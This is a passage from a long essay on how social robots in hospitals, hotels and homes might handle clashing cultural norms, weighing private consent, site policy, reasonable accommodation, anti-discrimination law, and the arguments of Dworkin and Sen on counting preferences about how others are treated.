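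Asking in private also helps. CancerNetwork describes a 37-year-old ultra-Orthodox Jewish mother with advanced pancreatic cancer. Her family asked the oncologist not to tell her how serious it was, and said that in their culture her husband and his rabbi would decide what she should know. When they were out of the room, she repeatedly told a junior doctor that she wanted to know. A robot that asked her in front of her husband might have got a different answer. To ask privately, the robot could show the question on a screen only she can see, or send it to her phone. It would then have to keep her answer private, even if her husband asked what she said.

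A robot's question can also suggest that it is willing to do what it asks about. Jackson and Williams (2022), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, showed 80 Americans one of two videos in which a man alone in an office tells a robot to steal the cash box. In one video, the robot asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it says it can't steal either box because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the question rated the theft as more permissible than people who saw the refusal. The data were about 19 times as likely if this difference was real as if there was none. Some of the difference may come from the refusal, which could have strengthened people's objection to stealing.

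Jackson and Williams propose that the robot check each possible meaning of what a person said before it replies, and drop any that are forbidden. If several remain, it asks which one the person meant. If one remains, it says what it is assuming and goes ahead, and if none remain, it explains why. A robot using this method would never ask a visitor whether he wants to hear his neighbour's test results. But the method needs a list of what is forbidden, and people sharing a room may disagree about what belongs on it.

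### Questions that offend

However a robot asks a question, it follows somebody's norms. If it asks the family at the hotel desk whom to greet first, it has to look at someone while it asks, and the grandfather will notice if it looks at his daughter. It also has to choose a form of address before it can ask which one people prefer. It can reduce the problem by asking the whole party, or by showing the question on a screen before anyone speaks.

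What the robot asks about can also offend people. A son who assumes staff will speak to him first may feel insulted if the robot asks whether it should, because the question implies doubt. His mother may feel just as insulted if the robot asks him for permission to talk to her.

Relatives sometimes fear that a conversation will do worse than offend. ACP's *Cultural differences complicate a terminal cancer diagnosis* (2008) describes two sons who insist that a hospital doctor not tell their 83-year-old mother that she is dying. They say that people in Russia, where she comes from, consider telling a patient this cruel, and that she has been terrified of cancer since it killed their father. They think the news might even make her suicidal. Asking her whom the staff should talk to would be less alarming than asking about her prognosis, but the sons may know better than the hospital how she would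 take it. A robot should leave such a conversation to a person who can see how she reacts and stop if needed.

### Who answers for the group

When a robot asks a group a question, the first or loudest person to reply may decide for everyone. Some families intend for one person to speak for the others. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* reports that relatives in Saudi Arabia often feel obliged to take over some or all of a patient's responsibilities, and frequently do so with the patient's consent. They regard women patients as especially vulnerable. If the patient is a woman, a robot that asks such a family at her bedside will probably hear from a man, whose answer may differ from hers.

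When a patient's son speaks for her, the robot can't tell by watching whether she asked him to or has given up trying to interrupt him. The usual solution is to ask the person affected first, alone if possible, because a robot that starts with the son may never find out what she wanted. If she says that her son decides, the robot can deal with him from then on without overruling anyone.

Asking works well when the choice mainly affects one person, such as the grandmother whose arm the robot might take. It doesn't help the two guests in the lobby, because the camera affects both of them. The robot could ask each of them privately, which would at least stop the more forceful guest from answering for both, but it would still need another rule to decide between their answers.

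### Consent before touch or recording

Asking is simpler when the question is about touch, because the robot usually needs an answer from only one person. But the answer is unreliable if people find it hard to say no. In Chen and colleagues' experiment with the robot nurse Cody, even participants who would have preferred not to be touched let it touch them again in a second trial. Some may have felt that the touch was part of the study, and a patient may feel similarly about being touched by her hospital's robot. "Shall I wipe your arm, or would you rather do it yourself?" is easier to refuse than "May I wipe your arm?" because it offers her an alternative.

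Asking aloud may also startle people, as Cody's spoken warning seems to have done. The warning made people feel more agitated. Of the 11 comparisons between warning and no warning, only this one remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Skin sensors suggested that people reacted to whatever the robot did first, whether it spoke or moved its arm. If a question has the same effect as a warning, a robot could gently get someone's attention before asking, for example with a light or a slow gesture.

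Consent to recording is harder to get. Unless people can answer on a screen, the robot has to listen to them to find out whether they mind being overheard. It also needs an answer from everyone in range, including people who come in later. If a single refusal is enough to keep the camera off, the robot is still applying the most-restrictive rule, but it uses people's actual answers, so they can lift restrictions it had only assumed.

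### People who cannot answer

Some people can't answer. They may be asleep, sedated, very young or too confused to understand what a camera does with their picture. Others could answer, but the robot has no time to ask them. At ten seconds each, asking fifty people at a departure gate would take more than eight minutes, and by then some of them would have boarded.

Asking in advance covers some of these cases. A patient can say before surgery what she wants the robot to do while she is unconscious. *COMMET* (2025) describes a home robot that uses a language model to predict how its user wants it to handle interruptions, such as when another person gives it an order in the middle of a task. The model works from five earlier cases, so the user doesn't have to decide every new one. But people change their minds, and none of the five cases comes from a visitor who walks in.

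For everybody else, the robot needs an openly stated default. It could display "My camera is off. Tap here if you need it on." People then know what will happen if they say nothing, and staying silent exposes nobody. The best default depends on what is at stake. A robot that gets no answer about a handshake should not reach out, but one that gets no answer from a patient on the floor should call a nurse at once. Many people will never answer, so the default, which the institution usually sets, will often decide what happens to them.

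## Following the site's policy

An institution that decides what its robot does when a patient stays silent could also decide how the robot treats everyone else. The operator, meaning the organisation or household that deploys the robot and is responsible for it, could set rules in advance for whom the robot speaks to first, when its camera is on and whom it may touch. The same rules would apply to everyone in the place, so the robot wouldn't have to guess anyone's culture or hold a vote among strangers.

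People can find out about a published rule before they arrive. If a hotel's booking page states that a robot films the lobby until midnight, a guest who objects can use the side entrance or book elsewhere. She can't plan ahead if the robot decides on the spot based on who is there. A fixed rule also treats like cases alike, so two families with the same request get the same answer regardless of how loud they are or how many relatives they bring.

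A guest who dislikes the robot's answer can argue that the site's rule is bad or that the robot misapplied it. She would find it much harder to contest the output of a language model that might have answered differently if she had phrased her request another way. A person is also responsible for the rule. If the robot offends the grandfather at the hotel desk, the manager can't blame the robot's judgment, because she chose the order in which it greets people. He can complain to her, and she can change that order.

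A policy also settles disputes that voting or asking can leave open, such as the one between two guests over a lobby camera, though not necessarily well. Its weakest point is notice. Telling people the rules in advance helps most when they can go elsewhere, and a patient who arrives by ambulance hasn't agreed to a policy just because it is posted on a website.

### How a policy reaches a robot

A robot needs a more detailed policy than a nurse, whom a hospital can tell to be discreet and trust to work out what that means. The operator can configure some of the policy in the robot's settings, such as its volume, languages, greeting and the hours when it may record. Other rules belong on the robot's map, where staff can mark a prayer room or a changing area as closed to it, always or at certain times. Signs let people change the rules without touching the software, as long as the robot can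 read them. For everything else, the robot needs a way to call a member of staff.

*WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks an instruction against such rules before the robot acts on it. The instruction might be to enter a room and talk to the people inside.

1. A language model lists what the instruction takes for granted, for example that the people inside are willing to receive a visit.
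2. The model names the evidence that would confirm or refute each assumption, such as a sign on the door.
3. The robot collects that evidence. It can look for itself, or query connected systems that hold calendars, access records or the institution's policies.
4. The model revises its list and keeps only the problems that the evidence supports.
5. The robot then goes ahead, asks for permission, refuses and offers an alternative, or refers the matter to a human authority.

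When several problems compete, safety comes first, then norms and ethics, then coordination between users, and finally efficiency. The language model can flag an instruction that may break a rule, but the system checks this before acting on it. The policy therefore has to be written down where the robot can look it up, including any customs that only the head receptionist knows.

The operator needs a separate policy for calling staff that sets who receives the call, how soon they must come and what the robot does until then. If the robot messages a nurse for Ruth and nobody comes for half an hour, the hospital's policy is in effect to leave her there.

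### A sign that each guest controls

Hotels dealt with a version of this problem long before they had robots. Typically, the same policy applies to every room. Staff knock and come in to clean unless a "Do Not Disturb" sign hangs on the door. Each guest can hang the sign for their own reasons, such as prayer or sleep, without explaining them.

The sign lets the hotel apply one rule to all guests and still treat them differently. The hotel doesn't need to know which communities value seclusion, and no guest has to persuade the others. A guest can also change her mind by taking the sign down. A robot can follow this rule about as easily as a cleaner can. In one of the test cases that Zhang and colleagues used, the robot was told to enter a room despite such a sign. It was supposed to ask for permission or stay out, and it did so in all five trials.

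The policy still needs a default, because many guests never touch the sign. A hotel could reverse the rule and let the robot in only when a guest hangs a "Please Clean" sign. This would protect guests who hadn't noticed the sign but leave more beds unmade. The hotel also needs an exception for emergencies, since a guest who has collapsed can't take the sign down.

A sign like this works because a door separates one guest's space from everyone else's. It works less well for a couple if the husband wants to sleep and the wife is waiting for towels, and a lobby has no doors between guests. Operators can sometimes create something similar, such as a card beside each hospital bed showing whether the robot may come past the curtain. But visitors can read the card too, so an instruction such as "Speak to my son about my results" belongs in the robot's records.

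### What operators in Dubai told researchers

Dubai is a good place to look for policies on clashing norms, because people of more than 200 nationalities live and work in the United Arab Emirates. *Stakeholder perspectives on designing socially acceptable social robots and robot avatars* (Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with ten people whose organisations had used social robots to serve customers there. They were a hospital's general director, the head of robotics at an airline or airport, a library's business analyst, an executive at a company that supplies social robots to businesses, and two people each from public transport, retail, and food service and delivery. One of the two from retail also worked in hospitality. The interviewees' experience ranged from two-day trials to deployments of more than seven years.

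Several interviewees wanted more languages for a multicultural public. One valued a robot that could talk to patients of different nationalities. Another, if forced to choose, would pick a touchscreen over speech because it would suit a more diverse audience. These answers mix experience with wishes, since the second part of each interview was about robots the organisations might use in future.

They also wanted a robot that few people would dislike. Nine of the ten interviewees accepted a design with a human shape and an obviously mechanical look, which one called "the most neutral one". That interviewee was thinking of a public of children and adults, so "neutral" referred to age rather than culture. Many preferred white, which they associated with cleanliness or found less tiring to look at. The interviewees were evenly divided on androids that closely resemble people. One suggested dressing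 them in an abaya or kandura, traditional robes of the region, while others thought that Arab customers might find such robots eerie.

One organisation preferred Pepper, the humanoid that CARESSES used, partly because it is only about four feet tall. "Pepper looks up at you, it gives you respect", the interviewee explained. This is a clever way to handle deference, because a short robot can show a grandfather and his daughter equal respect by looking up at both. But its height doesn't help it decide which of them to greet first, and it conveys little deference to a child or someone in a wheelchair, whose eyes may be level with the robot's.

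Aymerich-Franch and colleagues report no rule for customers whose norms clash, but the operators may have had one, because the published list of interview questions includes none about this. The closest thing they describe is a way to handle people who blocked a robot. At Expo 2020, a world's fair in Dubai, visitors kept stopping a delivery robot to play with it. They went on playing even when it played a recorded announcement that it was making a delivery or tried to go round them. The best strategy was to stand still until they got bored. When the same organisation used the robot in a residential area for a year and a half, people played with it less. A policy written for one site may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same robot and operator.

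The interviewees also disagreed about whether a robot should handle complaints. Six of the ten considered this a relevant task, but others thought it too important for a machine, and one worried that customers "might feel that they are not being taken seriously". If a policy is better than a machine's judgment because people can contest it, someone who can change the policy should hear their complaints.

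### Local habits in neutral wording

The main objection to site policy is that a rule may look neutral only to people who share the culture it came from. In *What's appropriate?!*, Lena Fiedler, a philosopher at the Technical University of Berlin, imagines a public robot that talks at a fixed volume, calls everyone "sir or madam" and speaks only German. It treats everyone the same, but its manners are those of a particular group. Fiedler thinks this would still be true if members of the public helped to design it.

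A uniform policy can favour one group even where no robots are involved. An employer that closes for Christmas gives everyone the same days off, but Christians get their holy day without using leave, while a Jewish or Muslim employee has to use leave or ask for a favour. In *Building the Future*, the report of a public commission on cultural differences in Quebec, Bouchard and Taylor (2008) call requests for non-Christian holidays legitimate because they correct an inequality.

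If a hotel manager tells a robot to greet people in order of arrival and look them in the eye, her own policy may be as biased as one learned from majority opinion.

Law offers little guidance so far. Fiedler notes that few rules cover robots in public spaces and that some of those fit badly. Regulations for autonomous robots in traffic restrict sound signals to warnings, so a robot on the street needs a special permit to greet people. The rule applies equally to everyone, but it also prevents a robot without a permit from giving spoken directions.

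Fiedler wants designers to start from values instead of existing manners, since some widely accepted norms are oppressive. She considers a list from Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow: respect for human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. An operator could use these values to reject a bad rule, such as one that lets a robot record people secretly. They are less useful for choosing between two decent rules, as in the hotel lobby, where privacy counts against the camera but the well-being of the woman waiting alone counts in its favour.

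The objection does not make site policy worse than the alternatives, because a robot has no neutral manner under any of them. A written policy at least lets people see the bias. But guests who know the local language and customs will find it easiest to complain, and the policy already suits them.

### Barry's uniform rules and Parekh's reply

If a uniform rule burdens some people more than others, the operator can keep it, drop it or make exceptions. The political philosopher Brian Barry defended uniform rules in *Culture and Equality* (2001). Times Higher Education's *Discord on the road to harmony* summarizes his view as being that cultural diversity has to measure up to liberal egalitarian principles, and that liberal theory doesn't need extending to suit cultural diversity. Barry usually responded to requests for exemptions by asking whether the rule was justified. He thought everyone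 should obey a justified rule, and that a rule should be dropped for everyone if the case for it was too weak.

Barry's approach is a useful test for robots' rules. Coggins and Steinert, for example, imagined a receptionist robot that asks visitors to uncover their faces. Barry's approach would require everyone to comply if the building needs to verify faces, but if a booking code would work just as well, the operator should stop asking anyone to uncover. Dropping such a rule is often easy, because a designer may have included it only for convenience.

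Barry also denied that a rule removes someone's opportunity just because her beliefs prevent her from taking it. Allen (2007), in *Effective Opportunity and Democratic Deliberation*, reconstructs the argument using the example of driving. Someone whose disability prevents her from driving lacks the opportunity to drive, while someone whose religion forbids it has the opportunity but declines to use it. On this view, opportunity is an objective fact about what is open to people, and a veiled visitor could use the receptionist robot if she chose.

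Bhikhu Parekh, a political theorist, considers opportunity "subject-dependent". He argues that something formally open to a person is not an opportunity for her if she lacks the cultural disposition to take advantage of it. His main example is the kirpan, a ceremonial knife that many Sikhs believe they must wear. A ban on carrying knives applies to everybody, but only a Sikh has to choose between obeying the ban and his religion. Parekh compares such beliefs to physical disabilities because both can stop people from taking part on equal terms.

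Barry thought this comparison would offend both wheelchair users, who wouldn't want their need treated as a kind of religious preference, and believers, who don't regard their faith as an unwelcome burden. He also argued that rights are unequal if only Sikhs may carry knives. Parekh conceded that there seems to be an inequality, but said it comes from applying the principle of equal respect in a different religious context.

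Barry and Parekh nevertheless agreed that Sikhs should be able to carry the kirpan. Barry accepted the exemption as a fair compromise between equality and other considerations, while Parekh thought equality itself required it. Parekh said there was no real policy difference between them.

Their reasons might still matter to an operator. If an exception is a compromise, a hotel can weigh it against the cost and perhaps withdraw it in a busy week. If equality requires the exception, the guest has a claim to it, and inconvenience is a much weaker reason for withdrawing it. Parekh seems more convincing about people who can't go elsewhere. A patient who goes untreated because she won't uncover her face for a machine would get little comfort from being told that she had the opportunity to be treated.

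Allen objects that both men settle what equal opportunity means before hearing from the minorities concerned. He wants minority speakers to have a real chance to change that meaning through public discussion, even if it sometimes stays the same. For an operator, this would mean consulting people before setting a policy's terms. If a hospital has already decided that equal treatment means identical greetings, asking patients to comment on the wording won't achieve much.

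### Reasonable accommodation

Canadian law makes exceptions to general rules through the duty of reasonable accommodation. If a rule looks neutral but indirectly discriminates against a group, an employer or institution must adjust it for a member of that group unless doing so would cause undue hardship. The person whose norms the rule burdens gets an exception, and the rule stays in force for everyone else.

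Gérard Bouchard, a historian and sociologist, and Charles Taylor, a philosopher, examined this duty for the government of Quebec after a series of public controversies. They distinguish the legal route, which goes through the courts, from the "citizen route", in which people and institutions negotiate a "concerted adjustment". They strongly prefer negotiation because it teaches people to manage their disagreements and avoids overloading the courts. They found that most requests already followed the citizen route.

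Bouchard and Taylor want institutions to judge each request separately, using some general guidelines. A request should protect or restore a right, and it must not infringe the rights of others. Requests that conflict with gender equality have little chance of being granted. In health care, Bouchard and Taylor rule out, in principle, any request that gives a woman inferior status to a man. People who refuse all compromise seriously weaken their own case.

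| Request | Likely answer |
| --- | --- |
| A patient asks the robot not to come past her curtain while she prays | Yes, since it protects her religious practice and costs others almost nothing |
| A visitor asks the robot to serve men before women | No, since it gives women inferior status |
| A guest asks the hotel to turn off the lobby camera | Perhaps a seat out of the camera's view, since other guests rely on it |
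| The same guest refuses the seat and every other compromise | No, since he won't negotiate |

The guidelines are harder to apply to the son at the bedside who wants news of his mother's health to go through him. If he asks for this against her wishes, he is asking the hospital to put her wishes second. But if she asks for it herself, Blackhall and colleagues would say she is exercising her autonomy, although the robot would still be doing what the son wanted.

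Accommodation works best in separable conflicts. In a joint conflict, such as the one over the lobby camera, an exception for one guest affects everyone. Even so, an institution can sometimes change a shared setting for a few people. Bouchard and Taylor would let Orthodox Jews put up an *erub* if it doesn't inconvenience others. An *erub* is a symbolic boundary, often of wire, within which they may carry things on the Sabbath. When a guest asks a hotel to move a camera by a few feet, the hotel could likewise consider whether the move would inconvenience others.

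Bouchard and Taylor don't think schools and universities have to provide permanent prayer rooms, although students may use empty rooms. They make an exception for prisons, hospitals and airports, because people who have to stay there can't visit a place of worship. By the same reasoning, a hospital or airport should be more willing than a hotel to adjust its robot's behaviour.

An operator may worry that one exception will lead to hundreds. In Quebec, Bouchard and Taylor found that requests for exceptions were relatively rare and that fears of a domino effect were unfounded. But those requests went to people, and making one took some effort. If guests could get an exception by tapping a robot's screen, many more might ask.

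### When clients want discrimination

Sometimes an institution must refuse a client's wish, however strongly the client feels about it. In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), the Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered a nursing home that followed its residents' racial preferences. Brenda Chaney, a black nursing assistant, received a daily assignment sheet noting that one resident "Prefers No Black CNAs" (certified nursing assistants). Chaney once found this resident on the floor, too weak to stand. She wanted to help, but the policy required her to leave the woman there and search the building for a white colleague.

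The court ruled that the policy broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, because it helped create a hostile workplace. The nursing home argued that Indiana's rules gave residents the right to choose who cared for them. The judges replied that a resident might be entitled to bring in an aide whom she paid herself, but the home couldn't assign its own staff by race to please her. If the state's rules had required this, federal law would have overridden them.

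The Seventh Circuit said an employer may respect a patient's wish for a carer of her own sex, but not of her own race, because undressing in front of the opposite sex affects her privacy. The judges compared this with changing rooms, which the law lets people separate by sex but not by race. So a cultural norm about modesty can justify an exception that a norm about race can't, even if patients hold both norms equally sincerely.

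The court also suggested that the nursing home could have told residents about its nondiscrimination policy before admitting them and obtained their written consent. The court's other suggestions were to try to change a hostile resident's behaviour or to tell all staff that they could ask for protection from harassment. A client's request does not always make the employer liable. Duane Morris' *EEOC Loses Big At The Seventh Circuit In Systemic Race Discrimination Case* describes a later decision in which the same court distinguished Chaney's case and found that the alleged racial harassment was not severe or pervasive enough.

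The ruling applies only partly to robots, because Title VII protects employees and a robot isn't one. A resident who sends a robot away doesn't humiliate it, and the nursing home can let her do so for any reason. If residents could choose a robot's voice and some chose based on the race they associated with it, no employee would lose an assignment. Black staff who overheard the choices might still feel much as Chaney did, and it is unclear whether a court would hold the employer responsible.

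The ruling is more directly relevant when a robot changes what people do. If the nursing home sent a robot to the resident's room so that Chaney didn't have to go, it would still be assigning Chaney's work by race. The same would be true if scheduling software made the assignment instead of a manager with a printed sheet. Remotely controlled robots also involve employees, so a traveller who asks an airport robot for an operator with a different accent may be rejecting a particular member of staff. A robot with a female voice doesn't satisfy a patient's wish for a woman carer if a man is watching through its camera while she undresses.

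Title VII doesn't protect guests and patients as customers, but other laws do. Another part of the same Civil Rights Act, for example, bars hotels from discriminating against guests by race. A hotel therefore couldn't defend a robot that ignored black guests by saying that its other guests preferred it that way.

### At home

A hotel's policy has some authority because the hotel is not one of the guests who disagree. In a multicultural home, whoever sets the robot's rules is usually part of the dispute. The grandson who thinks the robot should take his grandmother's arm may also be the only person with the password to its settings. She has no manager to complain to, and she can't easily move out if she dislikes the rules he chooses.

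The law also gives less protection at home. Title VII covers only employers with at least 15 employees, so it wouldn't normally apply to a family with one live-in carer. The manufacturer is outside the family, and it chooses the robot's default settings and who can change them. But it knows nothing about this household, and it will probably give control to the person who opened the account.

Buying a robot is a weak reason for having authority over other people. Suppose a daughter who lives abroad pays for a robot to look after her father. She can fairly decide how much to spend and perhaps which model to get. But her father has to live with it, and he may think the oldest person in a house makes its rules. His live-in carer, who spends more time with the robot than either of them, might expect some say over when it films her.

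Software can carry out a household's rule only if the household has one. In one test case from Zhang and colleagues, a parent wants the television off and a child wants it on, and the robot may either help them agree or apply a "household policy" based on their roles. A role-based policy is reasonable for a parent and a young child, but it wouldn't settle a dispute between two adults who each believe they have the right to run the house.

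Families could borrow the idea behind the "Do Not Disturb" sign and let each adult control what the robot does in their own bedroom and to their own body. The grandmother could then forbid it to touch her, no matter who paid for it. Somebody would still have to decide whether the camera is on in the living room. The robot would also have to accept settings from several people. If the app has a single administrator, the grandmother has to ask her grandson to enter her refusal, and he can remove it later without telling her.

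## Whether a norm about how others are treated should count

A grandson who deletes his grandmother's refusal from the robot's app may be doing it for her sake. He has a norm about how others should be treated, and he thinks the robot would look after her better if it followed his norm instead of hers. Three cases show different kinds of such norms.

- **The husband.** A woman with a bad hip is leaving a clinic. A robot offers her its arm and she accepts. Her husband objects, because he believes no machine should hold his wife.
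- **The grandfather.** A household robot brings a jug of water to the table. The grandfather expects it to pour for him before his granddaughter, who has been running about outside and is thirsty.
- **The guest.** In a hotel lobby, a robot with a man's voice shakes hands with a woman who has held out her hand. A guest who has never met her finds this indecent.

The husband's norm is about his wife's body, but he shares a life with her. The grandfather's norm is partly about himself, since he can't be first unless somebody else waits. The guest has no connection with the woman. If a robot gave every norm the same weight, the guest would have as much say as the woman herself over whether she shakes hands.

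### Personal and external preferences

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that some of these wishes shouldn't count. In 1977 he distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what goods and opportunities other people get (quoted in Chang 2000, *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*). The same policy can satisfy either kind. A white applicant to a law school that excludes black people might favour the exclusion because it improves his own chances, or because he despises them.

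A norm about how others are treated usually comes with an external preference, which is a preference about what other people get. The guest wants the woman not to have a handshake, rather than wanting one for himself.

In his 1981 essay *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, Dworkin criticizes the form of utilitarianism that aims to satisfy as many preferences as possible, weighted only by their strength. He thinks its appeal comes from treating everyone as equals. He imagines a community where many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. If officials add those wishes to the total, Sarah gets more than her share, just as if the constitution had given her preferences double weight.

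The same thing can happen at the dinner table. Say the granddaughter's wish to drink first has a strength of 3 and the grandfather's has a strength of 1. Two uncles already have drinks, but each wants the grandfather to go first, with a strength of 2. If the robot counts only what people want for themselves, the girl wins by 3 to 1. If it also counts the uncles' wishes, they add 4 to the grandfather's side and he wins by 5 to 3. Dworkin originally called this a form of double counting.

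Dworkin later argued that a person who adds up preferences on equal terms does so because she thinks nobody is entitled to more weight than anyone else. The uncles think the grandfather is entitled to more, so if she counts their view, she helps carry out a theory that her method rejects. Dworkin's harshest example is a Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied. Dworkin argues that a utilitarian can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like a children's game, but not between her own theory of justice and the Nazi's.

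Dworkin concludes that people have a right to "moral independence", meaning that nobody should lose liberties or opportunities merely because others consider their way of life ignoble or wrong. He also quotes a British committee on obscenity, which reported in 1979 that coercing people because others are upset by the mere thought of what they do would mean "denying any substantive individual liberty at all". By this standard, the guest's objection does not count against the woman's handshake.

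### What the distinction leaves out

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. If a man cares more about Sarah's success than about his own, an official who discards that preference doesn't seem to be treating him as an equal. Dworkin answered that this would be true of votes, because a man who votes for Sarah has used up his vote, but that he can add a preference about Sarah to the total without weakening his preferences for himself.

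Dworkin's answer matters for robots because some count votes and others might weigh wishes. Under majority rule, an uncle who votes for the grandfather has used his only vote, so nobody is literally counted twice. But the girl still loses to people who have nothing to drink or wait for. The deeper argument, which Dworkin relied on in the end, applies to both methods.

Chang thinks the charge of double counting assumes what it is meant to prove, because counting external preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. He also doubts that counting them is a contradiction. A utilitarian can think a political view is false, try to talk people out of it, and still count their disappointment. But she would be in the awkward position of making some people worse off to satisfy a view she rejects, and Chang finds this reason enough to leave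 external preferences out.

In practice, the distinction can also exclude too much. Love for a child is a preference about somebody else, and so is an opera singer's wish to please her audience, an example Chang takes from the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell. The economist John Harsanyi at first classed concern for one's family as personal, but later agreed with Dworkin that it should be left out. As a compromise, Chang would count a moral belief when it shapes how its holder wants to live, but not when the holder wants to impose it on someone else. If the husband refuses the robot's arm on principle, the robot should respect that, but it should not refuse his wife because of his principle.

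The husband may still know something useful. If he says that his wife bruises easily or that she fell the last time a machine held her left side, the robot should treat this as evidence. He is also entitled to try to change her mind, and the robot can wait while he does and then follow her answer. Dworkin makes a similar distinction about the campaign that led England to legalise homosexual relationships in 1967. The campaigners argued that the old law was unjust, and their argument didn't depend on how many people wanted reform.

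The grandfather is harder to classify because his motives are mixed. He may enjoy the honour of being first, which is personal, and also think that children matter less, which is external. Dworkin faced this problem with people who object to pornography on public display. He doubted that anybody could separate their tastes from their moral disapproval. His solution was to let mixed preferences justify a restriction only if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts, even in their own eyes. If the girl can wait ten seconds, the robot may pour for her grandfather first. If she is dizzy from the heat, it should pour for her. (A thirsty six-year-old may not agree that ten seconds is trivial.)

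### Sen's theorem with one robot

Leaving out norms about others has a cost, which the economist Amartya Sen proved in a short paper. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, began with the complaint that majority decisions are illiberal. He thought that whether you sleep on your back or your belly should be up to you, even if most of your neighbours are nosy enough to have a view. He considered methods for turning individual rankings into a group decision, and set three conditions:

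- **Unrestricted domain:** the method works whatever rankings people have.
- **Weak Pareto principle:** if everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- **Minimal liberty:** at least two people each have a pair of options between which their own preference decides.

No method can meet all three conditions and always identify a best option. Sen illustrated this with a prude, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but the result also applies to a robot serving several people.

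Viktor and Elena, the couple at the clinic, are now both unsteady, the corridor is wet, and the robot has time to help only one of them across. Viktor doesn't want a machine to hold him, but he would rather put up with that than watch it hold Elena. Elena would gladly take its arm, but she would prefer that Viktor take it because he falls more often.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
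| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viktor | Help nobody | Help Viktor | Help Elena |
| Elena | Help Viktor | Help Elena | Help nobody |

1. Viktor decides whether the robot holds him or nobody. He prefers nobody, so "help nobody" beats "help Viktor".
2. Elena decides whether it holds her or nobody. She prefers its help, so "help Elena" beats "help nobody".
3. Both of them prefer "help Viktor" to "help Elena", so by the Pareto principle "help Viktor" beats "help Elena".

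Every option loses to another one, so the robot has no best choice. The norms about how others are treated cause this problem. If Viktor and Elena each cared only about their own arm, the robot could help Elena and neither would object.

Each of the five answers escapes the cycle by giving something up.

| Answer | What the robot does in the corridor | Condition it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's own norm, applied to that person's body | Helps Elena | Pareto: both would rather it helped Viktor |
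| Majority rule | Helps Viktor or nobody, which tie | Liberty: neither of them has the final say over their own arm |
| Most-restrictive rule | Helps nobody, if Viktor's norms forbid both kinds of help | Liberty: Elena can refuse help but can't accept it |
| Asking | Helps Viktor, if he agrees to take Elena's place | Liberty in Sen's strict sense, because Viktor can waive his right |
| Site policy, such as "never touch visitors" | Helps nobody | Liberty, and Pareto too if the rule holds when everyone wants help |

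None of the five gives up the unrestricted domain, because a robot can't choose who walks into the building. A conversation might change what Viktor and Elena want, which would remove the conflict, but the robot can't count on that.

Philosophers and economists disagree about which condition to drop. Robert Nozick would always put rights first and let the group choose among the remaining options. Sen also wanted to drop the Pareto principle in some cases. Allan Gibbard kept the principle and made rights alienable, so that Viktor could accept the robot's arm in return for Elena going without. Sen objected that personal rights would then always give way to meddling. Chang sides with Gibbard because Viktor himself cares more about whether Elena takes the arm than about whether he does, and overruling him would be paternalistic.

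Gibbard's solution seems right for a robot only if Viktor actually agrees. Knowing how he ranks the options doesn't entitle the robot to grab him. Sen pointed out that the lewd man couldn't make sure the prude read the book, and Viktor could similarly agree and then shake the robot off halfway down the corridor. The robot should then release him and go back for Elena, because enforcing the bargain would mean holding on to a man who had told it to let go.

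Other critics reject Sen's definition of a right. According to *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992), it often conflicts with what people ordinarily mean by "a right". The paper's alternative uses a "game form", in which a right is the freedom to choose among one's own actions, and everyone's choices together determine the outcome. This describes consent better, since Elena is free to say yes and Viktor is free to say no. But if each answers only for their own arm, the robot helps Elena, and both still wish it had helped Viktor.

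Changing the definition of freedom doesn't necessarily resolve the conflict either. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds a version of it in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom. Elena might also see a steadying arm where Viktor sees a machine handling his wife. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even when people conceive of the same events differently.

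### When the family is the party concerned

The argument so far assumes that a robot touching Elena's arm concerns only Elena. In many traditions, it would also concern her marriage, and a stranger who touches a wife shames the household. A husband from such a tradition would say that the robot is touching his family and has asked permission from only one member of it. A designer who classifies his norm as one about how others are treated has already rejected that view.

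Communitarian philosophers object to liberalism on similar grounds. Michael Sandel criticised liberals for imagining a self that stands apart from its ties and chooses among them. Charles Taylor, who co-led the Quebec commission on accommodation, argued that people form their identities in dialogue with those close to them. If they are right, the wife's norm about herself came partly from her marriage, and the robot can't treat it as hers alone. Even Dworkin grants that people "understandably feel special responsibility" for the lives of others in their community, although he denies that their disgust can justify a ban. Sen (1996) later reconsidered, in *Rights*, how people form preferences in a society with "interdependent lives".

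Even if the family is the party concerned, it doesn't follow that the robot should obey the husband. His wife belongs to the family too, and they disagree about what it wants. To treat his answer as the family's, the robot would have to assume that husbands speak for wives, which may be what she disputes. The grandfather's case is different if the girl shares his norm and would be embarrassed to drink before him. The robot then respects both their views by pouring for him first, unless she really needs water.

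Relational theories of autonomy support the husband less than he might expect. Feminist philosophers such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar developed them to explain how relationships and social conditions help people run their own lives or prevent them from doing so. Some of these philosophers, including Stoljar and Marina Oshana, argue that a woman whom others have kept subordinate may lack autonomy even if she endorses her position. On that view, a wife's "ask my husband" deserves more scrutiny. But a robot at a clinic door would struggle to judge whether a stranger's marriage has oppressed her, and it would insult many women by trying.

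As with the patient and her son, the robot can ask the wife first and follow her husband if she says he decides. This isn't neutral, since a traditionalist can object that his tradition gives him authority that doesn't depend on her consent. But it lets women live as they choose whether or not they want their husbands to decide, while a rule that starts with the husband works only for those who do.

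The relational argument does show that the husband has something at stake, since any tension between the couple may continue after the robot leaves. The robot could ask the wife whether she would prefer its arm, a rail or her husband's arm. She might choose her husband's if he is steady enough, and the disagreement would not need to be settled.

### Counting only those exposed to the act

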